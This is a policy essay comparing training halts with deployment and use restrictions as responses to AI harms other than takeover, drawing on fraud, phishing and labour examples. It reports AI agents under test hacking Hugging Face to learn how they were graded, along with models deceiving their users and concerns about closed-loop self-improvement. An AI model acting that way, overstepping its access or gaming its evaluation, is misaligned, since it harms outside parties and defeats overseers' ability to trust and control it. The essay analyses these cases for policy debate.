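# Halting AI training or restricting deployment: which fits the risks other than AI takeover

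## How AI harms arise and where rules can act

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause *non-takeover harms*, which do not require an AI system to seize control from people. For example, criminals clone voices to defraud families, employers replace staff with software, and some people come to depend on companion chatbots. Two competing kinds of policy could address these harms. A *training halt* is a rule or agreement that stops developers from training models more capable than those that exist. A *deployment restriction* does not limit training, but limits whether, when, to whom or with what safeguards a developer makes a trained model available. Which of the two fits better depends a good deal on the steps that lead from training a model to someone being harmed, and on where along the way anyone can intervene.

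### From training run to everyday use

The models in dispute are general-purpose. They learn patterns from enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and can then do many kinds of task. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped to guide, divides the making of such a model into stages. Developers collect and clean the data, then begin pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's numerical parameters (its "weights") to fit the examples. Few firms try to build a leading system from scratch, because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

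In post-training, which follows pre-training, developers train the model further on examples from a particular field, or reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts post-training's traditional share at around 1% of the computation that goes into training a model, and reports that industry observers had come to estimate 10 to 20%. Models also do better on many tasks when they get more computing time to work out an answer. "Stop training" is therefore an inexact instruction, because a model that already exists can become noticeably more capable without a new pre-training run.

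Next the developer connects the model to other software, such as filters, web access and a chat window, and people start using it, often the developer's own staff first. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the term "internal deployment" for making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Harm is already possible at this stage, even though the public sees nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful in-house model to make money on the financial markets.

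A developer can release a model to outsiders in two main ways. The first is to offer it as a service, where customers send requests to computers the provider controls. This lets the provider block some requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and repair faults for everyone at once. The second is to publish an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall it afterwards, and a motivated user can train its safeguards away. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. Developers of weaker models can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This works even when the stronger model's weights are secret.

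The next stage is adoption. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the time of the same report. In some countries that was over half the population, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably remained below 10%. Adoption matters more than any other stage for some harms, such as job loss, because even a very capable model can't put people out of work until employers use it.

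### The causal chain

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arrange these events in a chain of five links. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular recipients:

1. Development: a developer creates the capability, here a model that can write such messages.
2. Diffusion: the capability becomes available to various users, criminals among them.
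3. Use: a cybercriminal automates messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer.
4. Initial harm: the messages work, and the criminal gets into sensitive files.
5. Impact: the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

The chain also covers accidents, where someone uses AI in a way that has a worrying chance of causing unintended harm.

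A policy can act just before any of the links. Bernardi and colleagues call measures that act before development or diffusion "capability-modifying", because they change which capabilities exist and who has them. Measures at later links are adaptation, which takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the damage. They compare this to climate policy, where governments can cut emissions or prepare for the warming that happens anyway. Adaptation can be avoidance (making a harmful use harder or costlier), defence (making it less likely to succeed) or remedy (limiting the damage if it succeeds).

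A training halt acts at the very start of the chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a draft of one. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of AI takeover. Under the agreement, states would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while people kept access to current AI. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many. The agreement would also limit large-scale post-training of older models, but its full 2025 text concedes that nobody can feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public.

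*Pacing* acts at the same point, but it slows the development of more capable models instead of stopping it. It entered wider politics in July 2026, when employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Deployment restrictions apply after a model is developed but before it spreads widely. A developer might release a model to progressively larger groups, offer it only as a service, or cut off customers who break the terms. Limits that apply only to public release don't restrict internal deployment, whereas a training halt would prevent the more capable in-house model from being built.

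A *use-based rule* governs what people and firms may do with AI, whatever model they use. The European Union's AI Act contains such rules as well as duties on developers. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), Article 5 prohibits a list of uses, and Article 26 requires users to follow the developer's instructions, keep competent people in charge, check their input data, keep logs and suspend the system if risks emerge. Criminal penalties count as avoidance in the scheme of Bernardi and colleagues because the threat of punishment deters people before they commit a crime.

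*Resilience*, finally, is society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm when the capability behind it is widely available. In the phishing case, it includes training staff to spot suspicious messages and letting very few of them open the most sensitive files. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work for AI, though similar measures have a decent record in other fields, such as disaster planning.

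These placements are less exact than they look. For instance, a watermark that a developer builds into a model's output changes the capability, but it is useful because it helps someone later in the chain spot a fake.

### One fraud campaign

A gang can phone parents in the cloned voices of their children and ask for money, and cases like this are well documented. Bengio and colleagues describe people who sent money to impostors posing as a loved one, and executives who authorised transfers of millions. In one study they cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Nobody knows precisely how common the crime is or how much AI has added to it, partly because embarrassed victims do not report it.

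Some invented numbers show what each policy would change. If the gang makes 10,000 calls, one parent in a hundred pays, and the average payment is $2,000, the gang takes $200,000.

A training halt would not reduce that sum, since the gang already has its tools, but it could prevent the next increase. If a more capable model could keep up a long, convincing conversation and so double the number of parents who pay, the halt would save parents the extra $200,000. It would save less if the gang could get the same improvement from better software around an old model, or from a voice tool too small for the halt to cover. Pacing would postpone the increase, which helps to the extent that banks and families use the time to prepare.

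Suppose instead that the company behind the best voice service detects the gang and closes its account. The gang turns to an open-weight tool that fools half as many parents, and its takings fall to $100,000. The benefit of a deployment restriction depends on how much better the restricted model is than the best one criminals can get elsewhere. The restriction achieves very little if the free tool is just as good, but it may end the campaign if there is no free tool.

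A use-based rule is weaker against this gang than against more respectable users. Fraud is already a crime, and a second law against cloning a voice without consent will do little to deter people willing to commit it. Such a law could still influence the legitimate company that sells the cloning service, because the company has assets and a reputation to lose.

Resilience measures act on the parents and their banks. If banks held unusual transfers for a day, and half of the parents rang their children in the meantime, the gang's takings would drop to $100,000 whichever model it had used. The same delay would also halve the takings from a better model. Reimbursing victims would leave the gang with its money but save the family from ruin.

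The measures also compound. With the account closed and the transfers delayed, the gang is left with a quarter of its original takings, or $50,000. (This assumes that the gang does not respond by making more calls. Cheap automation makes that assumption a generous one.)

### The 2023 letter and the questions it left

The argument over where to intervene became public on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It had 27,565 signatures by early May. The signatories worried first about two more familiar risks, machines filling public information channels with propaganda and the automation of jobs, and then about losing control of civilisation to nonhuman minds. Their central demand was that all laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then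 OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

The demand does not seem to match the first two worries. GPT-4 could already write propaganda, and the proposed pause did not apply to it. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not cover systems already on the market, and that AI systems "of any capacity" cause harms such as misinformation and damage to workers.

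Besides the pause, the signatories called for watermarking, auditing, liability for AI harms, and institutions able to handle economic and political disruption, nearly all of which act later in the chain. They wanted the pause partly to allow time to build these things and to "give society a chance to adapt". It is doubtful that six months would have helped with that, and the Future of Life Institute itself expected the work to take longer. Other critics objected to the lost benefits and the difficulty of enforcement, as in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*.

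The letter did not settle where a given harm originates (in the making of a new model, in its release, or in its use) or where along that chain it is best controlled. These are separate questions, so a rule about future models may still help against fraud even though fraudsters work with models that already exist. AI-enabled fraud requires a model, access to it, a criminal and an unprotected victim, and removing any of these would prevent it. Which one to remove depends on how many people a rule must reach, whether they would obey it, what useful activity it would also stop, and whether the capability has already spread.

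A harm that begins with users may still be easiest to control through developers. Criminals are numerous and hard to find, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. The Future of Life Institute likewise stressed that its proposed pause concerned "a very small pool of actors". But this advantage does not last for any given level of capability, because more organisations become able to reach it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. To keep GPT-3's level of capability out of circulation, a government would by then have had to supervise all of them, and it still could not have retrieved the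 copies already downloaded.

There are also harms that begin with the developer but that a training halt would not prevent. Several studies cited by Bengio and colleagues found that products which developers had optimised for user engagement, including some AI companions, can foster psychological dependence. This harm comes from a design decision that doesn't require a more capable model, so a halt would leave the products as they are, while a rule about how companies may design companion chatbots would change them.

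For job losses, the best place to act may be even further from the origin. A new model might make it possible to replace a worker, and an employer might then decide to do so. A government could try to prevent either step, or it could allow both and pay the worker. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a payment larger than the lost wage would leave the worker better off, at least financially.

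## The case for restricting deployment and use

Every proposal for a training halt meets the objection that critics raised against the 2023 letter: its supporters want to prevent models that do not exist yet, while people are suffering harm from models that do. This is the *mismatch argument*. It holds that a training halt is a poor remedy for non-takeover harms because they come from the deployment and spread of existing models. Some of the AI industry's fiercest critics make this argument, and so does an employee of one of its investors. In its strongest form it has four premises:

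1. The harms occur in use. A trained model hurts nobody until someone puts it to work.
2. Existing models suffice for them. Fraudsters, abusers and careless employers do not need anything more capable than what they have.
3. A halt leaves those models in use, and people would go on finding new uses for them.
4. Rules nearer the harm cost less in lost benefits. A law against one harmful use spares all the others, whereas a halt gives up everything the next model would have been good for.

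If all four premises hold, a halt would be expensive and do little for the people AI is hurting today. Governments should then work on deployment, use or resilience instead, provided that such measures work. That condition is a fifth premise, and proponents of the argument usually discuss it less than the other four.

### Where the harm occurs

The simplest reason to think that harm occurs in use is that a model does nothing on its own. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems, makes this point in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), against a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and that it affects the world only once somebody connects it to a system that can act. He infers that "developing a model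 cannot be a harmful activity" and that regulators should concern themselves with usage. In a footnote he allows that developers should still think about ethics and impact, but he denies that anyone has to ensure a model's safety during development.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view with a more concrete argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They separate inventing AI methods from building products, and both from people and firms adopting those products. They think risks and benefits arise mainly at the later stages, so how fast methods improve is not directly relevant to AI's effects on society. They want developers to be transparent, but otherwise think regulators have been right to emphasise use.

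Events in the summer of 2026 made this view harder to hold. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI was testing hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) mentions further attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and stresses that the developers had not released the models involved. It also cites a news report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of experiments that had gone wrong, though that number doesn't measure how many of them hurt an outsider.

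Howard could answer that OpenAI was using its agents when it tested them. That answer works only if "use" includes whatever a developer does in its own laboratory, and the premise then gives no reason to direct rules at customers and the public. Neither a law on how banks or hospitals use AI nor a limit on public release would have helped Hugging Face.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how the companies organise their safety work. But they say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the incident supports a rule on how developers test models more than it supports a training halt.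 MacCarthy and Beier draw a similar lesson, and ask policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out another class of harm that rules on users cannot address. A model might deceive or defraud its user because of a tendency it picked up in training. The user is the victim and generally cannot detect the tendency, so it makes little sense to put the legal duty on the user.

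The premise also fits poorly with some of the harms that its earliest proponents had in mind. On March 31, 2023, four researchers who had worked on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, responded to that year's letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They complained that the letter's signatories had addressed none of the ongoing harms, and listed worker exploitation and "massive data theft", the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. Synthetic media fits the premise well, but data theft does not, because a company takes the data to train a model, before anyone can deploy it. A training halt would help a little with data theft, since developers would have less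 reason to collect more data, but it would do nothing for the artists whose work has already gone into existing models.

### What existing models are enough for

The premise that existing models suffice is strongest for harms made up of ordinary tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor also use phishing as their example. Much of the attacker's work, such as scanning social media profiles and writing tailored messages, is work that a marketing department might also request. The way the attacker combines these steps makes them an attack, but that information is in the attacker's own software, which the model cannot access. The model therefore cannot distinguish an attacker's request for a persuasive email from a marketer's.

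The attack in this example needs only a moderately capable model, so stopping the development of better ones does not prevent it. Nor can a developer remove the danger by training the model to refuse, unless it also refuses legitimate marketing requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think such training helps reduce offensive outputs and deter casual wrongdoers. But they argue that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff who know what to look for.

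Some harms do not need a modern model. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 applications in which institutions predict how individuals will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Restricting the training or release of frontier models will not help people whom such a score treats unfairly, but a rule on how courts and welfare agencies may use predictions might.

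A sepsis prediction tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals is another such case. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a sign that the doctor already suspected the infection. The failure did not require a more capable model, and testing the tool under real hospital conditions would have been the obvious way to catch it.

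None of this shows that existing models could cause all the harm to come. Today's models let criminals write convincing emails, but future models may let them do worse. This matters most for difficult tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the argument's best-known proponents, say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in cybersecurity. They now consider it plausible that more capable agents will give attackers the advantage over defenders.

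### What a halt would leave running

A halt to training would leave existing models in use, and their use would probably grow, because people have so far used only part of what these models can do. The unused part is called a *capability overhang*. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which showed up in productivity statistics only some forty years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the whole factory around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. If AI spreads in a similar way, firms could spend decades working out how to use the models of 2026, and any harms that grow with adoption would keep growing during that time despite the halt.

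However, slow adoption does not protect against criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. A criminal working alone can use a new tool on the day they get it.

Others doubt that adoption is slow. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect much faster change, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying a sepsis tool, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having chosen to adopt it.

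If people adopt AI that fast, even more of it would remain in use after a halt to training. But rules about use would also be harder to enforce. An inspector can examine a tool that a hospital has bought and installed, but would find it much harder to examine what a doctor types into a phone between patients. The company that runs the chatbot is easier to find than its users, so informal adoption favours restrictions on deployment over rules for the professions.

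### What each kind of rule costs

Steven Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026) gives the fullest defence of the premise about costs. Koonin, a former US under secretary for science now at the Hoover Institution, complains that people talk about "regulating AI" as if it were one project. He distinguishes regulating the domestic use of AI, in areas such as hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and policing, from regulating the development of more capable models at the global frontier. He considers the first feasible and already under way. On the second, he thinks no single country can control what others build, and he doubts that anyone could verify a limit. In his view, treating the two as one makes control of development look more feasible than it is.

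Koonin then compares AI with a nuclear weapons programme, which most countries could give up without their citizens missing it. Giving up AI development, by contrast, would mean forgoing better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery, higher crop yields and improved weather forecasts, so the opponents of restraint would include oncologists and farmers. He expects no administration could resist them for long.

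The loss would be real, but smaller than Koonin's way of counting suggests. He stresses that the benefits are "arriving now", which means they come from existing models. Doctors, farmers and criminals would all keep those models under a training halt. Doctors and farmers would lose the additional benefit of better ones.

Proponents of the mismatch argument say that a halt would prevent little harm, because existing models are enough to cause it, but would sacrifice great benefits. These claims are in tension, since together they assume that the next models will add much more to the benefits than to the harms. That is plausible for fraud, because tricking someone out of their savings is easier than discovering a drug, so AI becomes good enough for criminals sooner than for chemists. It does not hold for cyberattacks, because a model that is better at finding flaws for defenders to repair is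 also better at finding them for attackers to exploit.

Narayanan and Kapoor would respond that the benefits of AI in cybersecurity tend to outweigh the harms. Google, for example, has built language models into its tools for fuzzing, a technique that feeds software unusual inputs to expose its flaws. Owners can search their own systems before intruders do, and can see more of them. Government restrictions on AI would therefore deprive defenders of useful tools while determined adversaries trained their own models. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2025. The argument is weaker now that Narayanan and Kapoor both think the harms might come to outweigh the benefits, and it also assumes that owners fix the flaws they find.

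Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay adds an argument from liberty. They consider a government intervention "extraordinary", and in need of stronger justification, to the extent that it has three features: it anticipates harm instead of responding to it, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They mainly criticize limits on what AI companies may release, but a training halt plainly has the first two features, and it would have the third if a president imposed it by emergency order.

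Kapoor and Narayanan also give the example of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, because it feared that criminals would use the software to hide from the police. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. The episode shows how much benefit a precautionary restriction can block if it lasts. It is only suggestive evidence about AI, since Kapoor and Narayanan could choose among many technologies, and they themselves mention dynamite, for which the public accepted wider government powers.

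Their second criterion also weakens the case for a halt less than it seems to, because measures close to the harm often burden innocent people too. Bank customers who wait a day for a transfer and office workers who sit through a course on suspicious emails have not defrauded anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that resilience does not impose costs on AI companies, but someone still pays for it, often a school, a hospital or the taxpayer.

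Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute the premise about costs, arguing that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules on developers because many more people have to comply. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025 and that had counterparts in at least a dozen other states. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like jobs, loans, insurance or education. The bill also covered the small decisions that lead up to a large one. An employer who advertised a job on social media might therefore have had to write an assessment of the algorithm that decides who sees the advertisement, and an employer who had a chatbot help draft the job description might have had to write one for the chatbot.

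These are worst-case readings, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a court might have rejected them as absurd, but the employer would not have known that in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that such laws would lead some firms to avoid AI altogether and others to leave every decision about it to senior management, even though new technologies tend to spread best through decentralised experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly worry about laws that label an entire field, such as hiring or insurance, as high-risk, because the label would cover both a program that rejects applicants and one that merely reads scanned forms.

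A rule that acts nearer the harm does not always impose a smaller burden. A law against making sexual images of real people without their consent would burden almost nobody with an honest purpose, but a law requiring paperwork for every AI-assisted decision might burden most of the economy. Whether a rule on use is less burdensome than a training halt therefore depends on the rule, and people who defend rules on use in general have not made that comparison.

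Ball and Ramakrishnan do not recommend a halt either. They would regulate the large developers as companies, the way governments regulate banks, perhaps starting with those that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This regulation could cover how a company tests its models, guards its secrets and uses its systems internally, all of which a rule for customers would miss.

### What would replace a halt

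People who agree that a halt is the wrong tool disagree widely about what to do instead. The least demanding proposal comes from Perault (2025), who argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments should enforce existing laws and pass new ones only where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits exceed the costs. Laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection already apply to people who use AI, though prosecutors may need technical training to enforce them. Perault points out that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but does not prescribe how to make hammers. Legislators likewise left the basic protocols of the internet alone and held people responsible for what they did with them.

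Matt Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Much of his essay is about start-ups that cannot afford the lawyers they would need under development rules, and his employer makes money when such start-ups succeed. His argument could still be right, but the argument itself has weaknesses. Authorities can only punish culprits they can reach, and the gang that clones voices may be in another country or impossible to trace. Punishment also comes after the victim has lost the money. The hammer is a poor comparison for a model that a company runs as a service, because a hammer's manufacturer cannot see or stop what buyers do with it, while an AI company can monitor its customers and close their accounts.

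Howard wants more regulation than that. He supports the European approach of regulating high-risk applications, and would require developers to publish information about their data and models, similar to nutrition labels on food. Anyone planning to connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and in some cases pass safety checks and audits beforehand. Makers of general-purpose tools would not normally be liable for what others did with them unless they had been negligent.

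Gebru and colleagues would make the builders of generative systems accountable for their products' outputs, require them to disclose their training data and model architectures, and ensure that people always know when they are looking at synthetic media. A company whose image generator produced sexual pictures of a real person would be accountable for them, along with the person who requested them. These rules would burden the AI industry much more than Perault has in mind, and could burden some companies more than a temporary halt would.

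Gebru and colleagues also object to the idea that society must adapt to whatever AI companies decide to build. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, mainly recommend resilience, which for them includes protecting the free press and fair labour markets, requiring companies to report incidents, shielding whistleblowers, building early-warning systems and helping defenders adopt AI. They consider most of these measures worthwhile however AI turns out. They treat promoting competition and open-weight models separately, because it might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to pursue it cautiously.

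They argue for resilience because it still offers protection when one defence fails. A policy of *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, has a single point of failure. If someone steals a model's weights, or a researcher finds a much cheaper way to train one, the protection disappears at once and no other defence is ready. If defences are instead spread among banks, email providers, hospitals and software companies, an attacker who gets past one still faces the rest. Nonproliferation can even create weaknesses, because when everyone depends on the same few models, a flaw in one exposes many users at once. Computer worms in the 2000s spread so widely partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

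The objection to a chokepoint applies to restrictions on release as well as to a training halt, so someone can accept the whole mismatch argument and still oppose restricting deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose bans on open-weight models and licences for distributing powerful ones. Howard fears that if the public can reach models only through a restricted service, the few people with full access will become too powerful. Koonin thinks requiring safety tests before release is unlikely to be effective, and proposes that American developers keep records of their models' capabilities, test results and incidents for a government body to inspect.

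Kapoor and Narayanan make exceptions. They say that evaluating models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. They question how long that help would last, since they estimate that widely available models are a few months behind the best ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments are not providing resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they do not think the US federal government is good at any of these. Restricting a handful of companies is easier because the executive branch can do it alone. They would rather fix ordinary policymaking than give up on it. That may well be the right aim, but until it is achieved, their case for resilience over restriction is weaker. An underfunded resilience programme is not clearly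 better than a restriction that can be evaded. Even if securing hospitals is the better policy, it has no benefit when the government will not pay for it.

By November 2026 their position had broadened. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation devoted to these questions and called for a wide portfolio of defences. They described resilience as the most neglected part and wrote that it "must become central". Such a portfolio can include some rules on development.

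### Politics, and an exception for automated research

Koonin also supports the mismatch argument with a political claim. He says American resistance to AI is overwhelmingly about deployment and use, meaning its energy needs and its role in hiring, policing, content moderation and the media. He does not think the public objects to the country's position at the frontier. If he is right, rules on use would have more popular support than a halt. But he cites no survey, and energy is a doubtful example because training also uses a great deal of it. Public opinion may also have shifted since he wrote in June 2026. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan were reporting that warnings about existential risk and calls to slow AI development had increasingly reached the broader public.

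That same month Narayanan himself singled out one kind of development as fit for regulation, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a closed loop. Anthropic had published a chart of how much of its research work AI was doing, and some readers took it as a sign that AI would soon be improving itself explosively. Narayanan disagreed. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task they can clearly specify, because they will still handle the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people regular opportunities to oversee the process. In his view, the danger would come if a company removed people from the work and closed the loop. He called this "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than other candidates, such as thresholds based on computing power.

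This limits how far the mismatch argument reaches, even for someone who accepts most of it. The argument relies on a delay between building a model and using it, while customers, regulators and industries adapt. In a closed loop, where the developer uses each model to build the next, there is hardly any delay. The AI Futures Project had made a similar point against Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that AI laboratories face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can start using a new model immediately, so they avoid the delays that slow adoption elsewhere.

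Narayanan's concern here is mainly that people could lose control of AI research, and it has little to do with fraud or deepfakes. Such a rule also would not halt training. It would prohibit one way of making models without limiting how capable they could become, so a company that kept its researchers involved could go on training stronger ones.

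## The case for halting or slowing the training of new models

Narayanan would regulate one way of building AI and leave most other development alone. Others want to halt or slow the training of more capable models, and they have four replies to the mismatch argument. Parts of these replies go back to the white paper that Howard criticised. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described three problems with models capable enough to threaten public safety. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so a developer may not learn what a model can do until after training or even releasing it. Deployed models are hard to secure against misuse, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Capabilities also proliferate, because other people steal models, copy them or train their own.

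Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess risks, let outsiders examine their models and monitor those models after release. They discussed requiring licences but did not conclude that training should stop. They considered only severe risks, so their reasoning applies more readily to an attack on a power grid than to someone who can't stop talking to a companion chatbot.

### The best available model sets a ceiling

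People can't use AI to do what no AI can do yet, so the most capable model available to them limits the worst harm they can cause with AI, and a more capable model raises that limit. This argument assumes that existing models are not enough to cause at least some harms. Its strength for each harm depends on a new model's *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. That risk could be small for voice cloning and large for hacking.

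*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) applies this reasoning to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was no better behaved and considerably more capable could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm would be of the same kind but potentially larger, and it could happen by accident, without any agent trying to rule over people.

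Capabilities tend to arise unexpectedly, which strengthens this argument. Developers who knew in advance that their next model would be good at hacking hospitals but otherwise harmless could train it and restrict that one ability. If they discover the ability only after training, the model already exists before anyone knows what to restrict.

Still, limiting the worst possible harm does not limit total harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI-enabled fraud costs a country $10 billion a year, and that the next generation of models would add a one-in-fifty chance each year of a cyberattack costing $300 billion. A halt would save the country an expected $6 billion a year from such an attack but would not reduce the $10 billion lost to fraud. People who agree on these figures could still disagree about which policy is more urgent, depending on whether they care more about today's victims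 or the worst case.

A halt to training would not completely stop the ceiling from rising either, since developers could keep improving their existing models. The argument therefore supports a halt only to the extent that training new models raises the ceiling most. It also supports limits on large-scale post-training, which can raise the ceiling too.

### Nobody can recall a copied model

Some supporters of a halt accept that harm occurs when models are used, but doubt that anyone can still prevent it at that stage. They reject the assumption that measures applied after training will work, which is the premise that proponents of the mismatch argument discuss least. A developer can keep a dangerous model on its own computers and screen every customer, but this protection lasts only until someone copies the weights.

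LLaMA is the standard example of a deployment restriction that failed. In February 2023 Meta began offering the weights of this language model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. LLaMA was not very dangerous, but the weights of a dangerous model could leak in the same way.

How far this supports a halt depends on how the capability spreads. A model that is never trained cannot be stolen, so a halt removes the risk of theft, while a deployment restriction leaves it in place. Preventing a developer from publishing its weights does not require a halt, since a government could forbid publication and still allow training. If a rival independently trains an equally capable model, a halt that applies only to the leading companies just delays proliferation. To prevent it, either a halt or a restriction on release would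 have to cover the followers as well.

Another argument for caution is that a government can lift a delay later, but it can't recall a model's weights once they are released. When nobody knows how dangerous the model is, this is a reason to wait, even for someone who thinks the model is probably safe.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. If the next model would have sped up a cure, people who die of the disease during a halt will not benefit when training resumes. So the argument from caution works best for models whose danger is hard to assess and whose extra benefits are modest, but it is hard to know in advance which models those are.

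### Institutions need time

Measures taken after training may also take too long to work. A legislature needs months or years to pass a law, and a hospital needs a budget before it can replace old software. If models improve faster than these defences can be put in place, each defence will be out of date when it arrives.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Amodei likewise says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about summer 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI.

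Slowing the release of new models might give institutions time to catch up. Suppose developers release a much better model every four months, and banks take a year to develop and install a defence against it. The banks' newest defence is then always three generations behind. If developers release a model every eight months instead, the banks are one or two generations behind. After a halt, they catch up within a year and stay caught up unless AI improves in ways the halt doesn't prevent. On this view, a halt helps even though existing models stay in use, because institutions need a fixed set of models in order to adapt.

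The arithmetic assumes that each generation of models requires a new defence, but many defences do not need updating for each new model. Examples include a one-day hold on unusual bank transfers and payments to people who have lost their jobs. Time matters most where the defence must closely match the attack, such as when companies must repair software flaws before somebody exploits them.

Extra time also helps only if researchers can use it, which is why Amodei says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents, and he compares studying them to learn about the dangers of later models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers would learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

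That answer works for alignment research, meaning work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. It works much less well for banks, schools and employment offices, which could have begun adapting to the models of 2023 and in many cases did not. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments are failing to provide resilience. Slowing the training of new models could help a lot if governments are failing because events keep overtaking them, but not if they lack money or political will. Both explanations are probably true in different places, which makes it hard to give a general answer.

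### A few developers or millions of users

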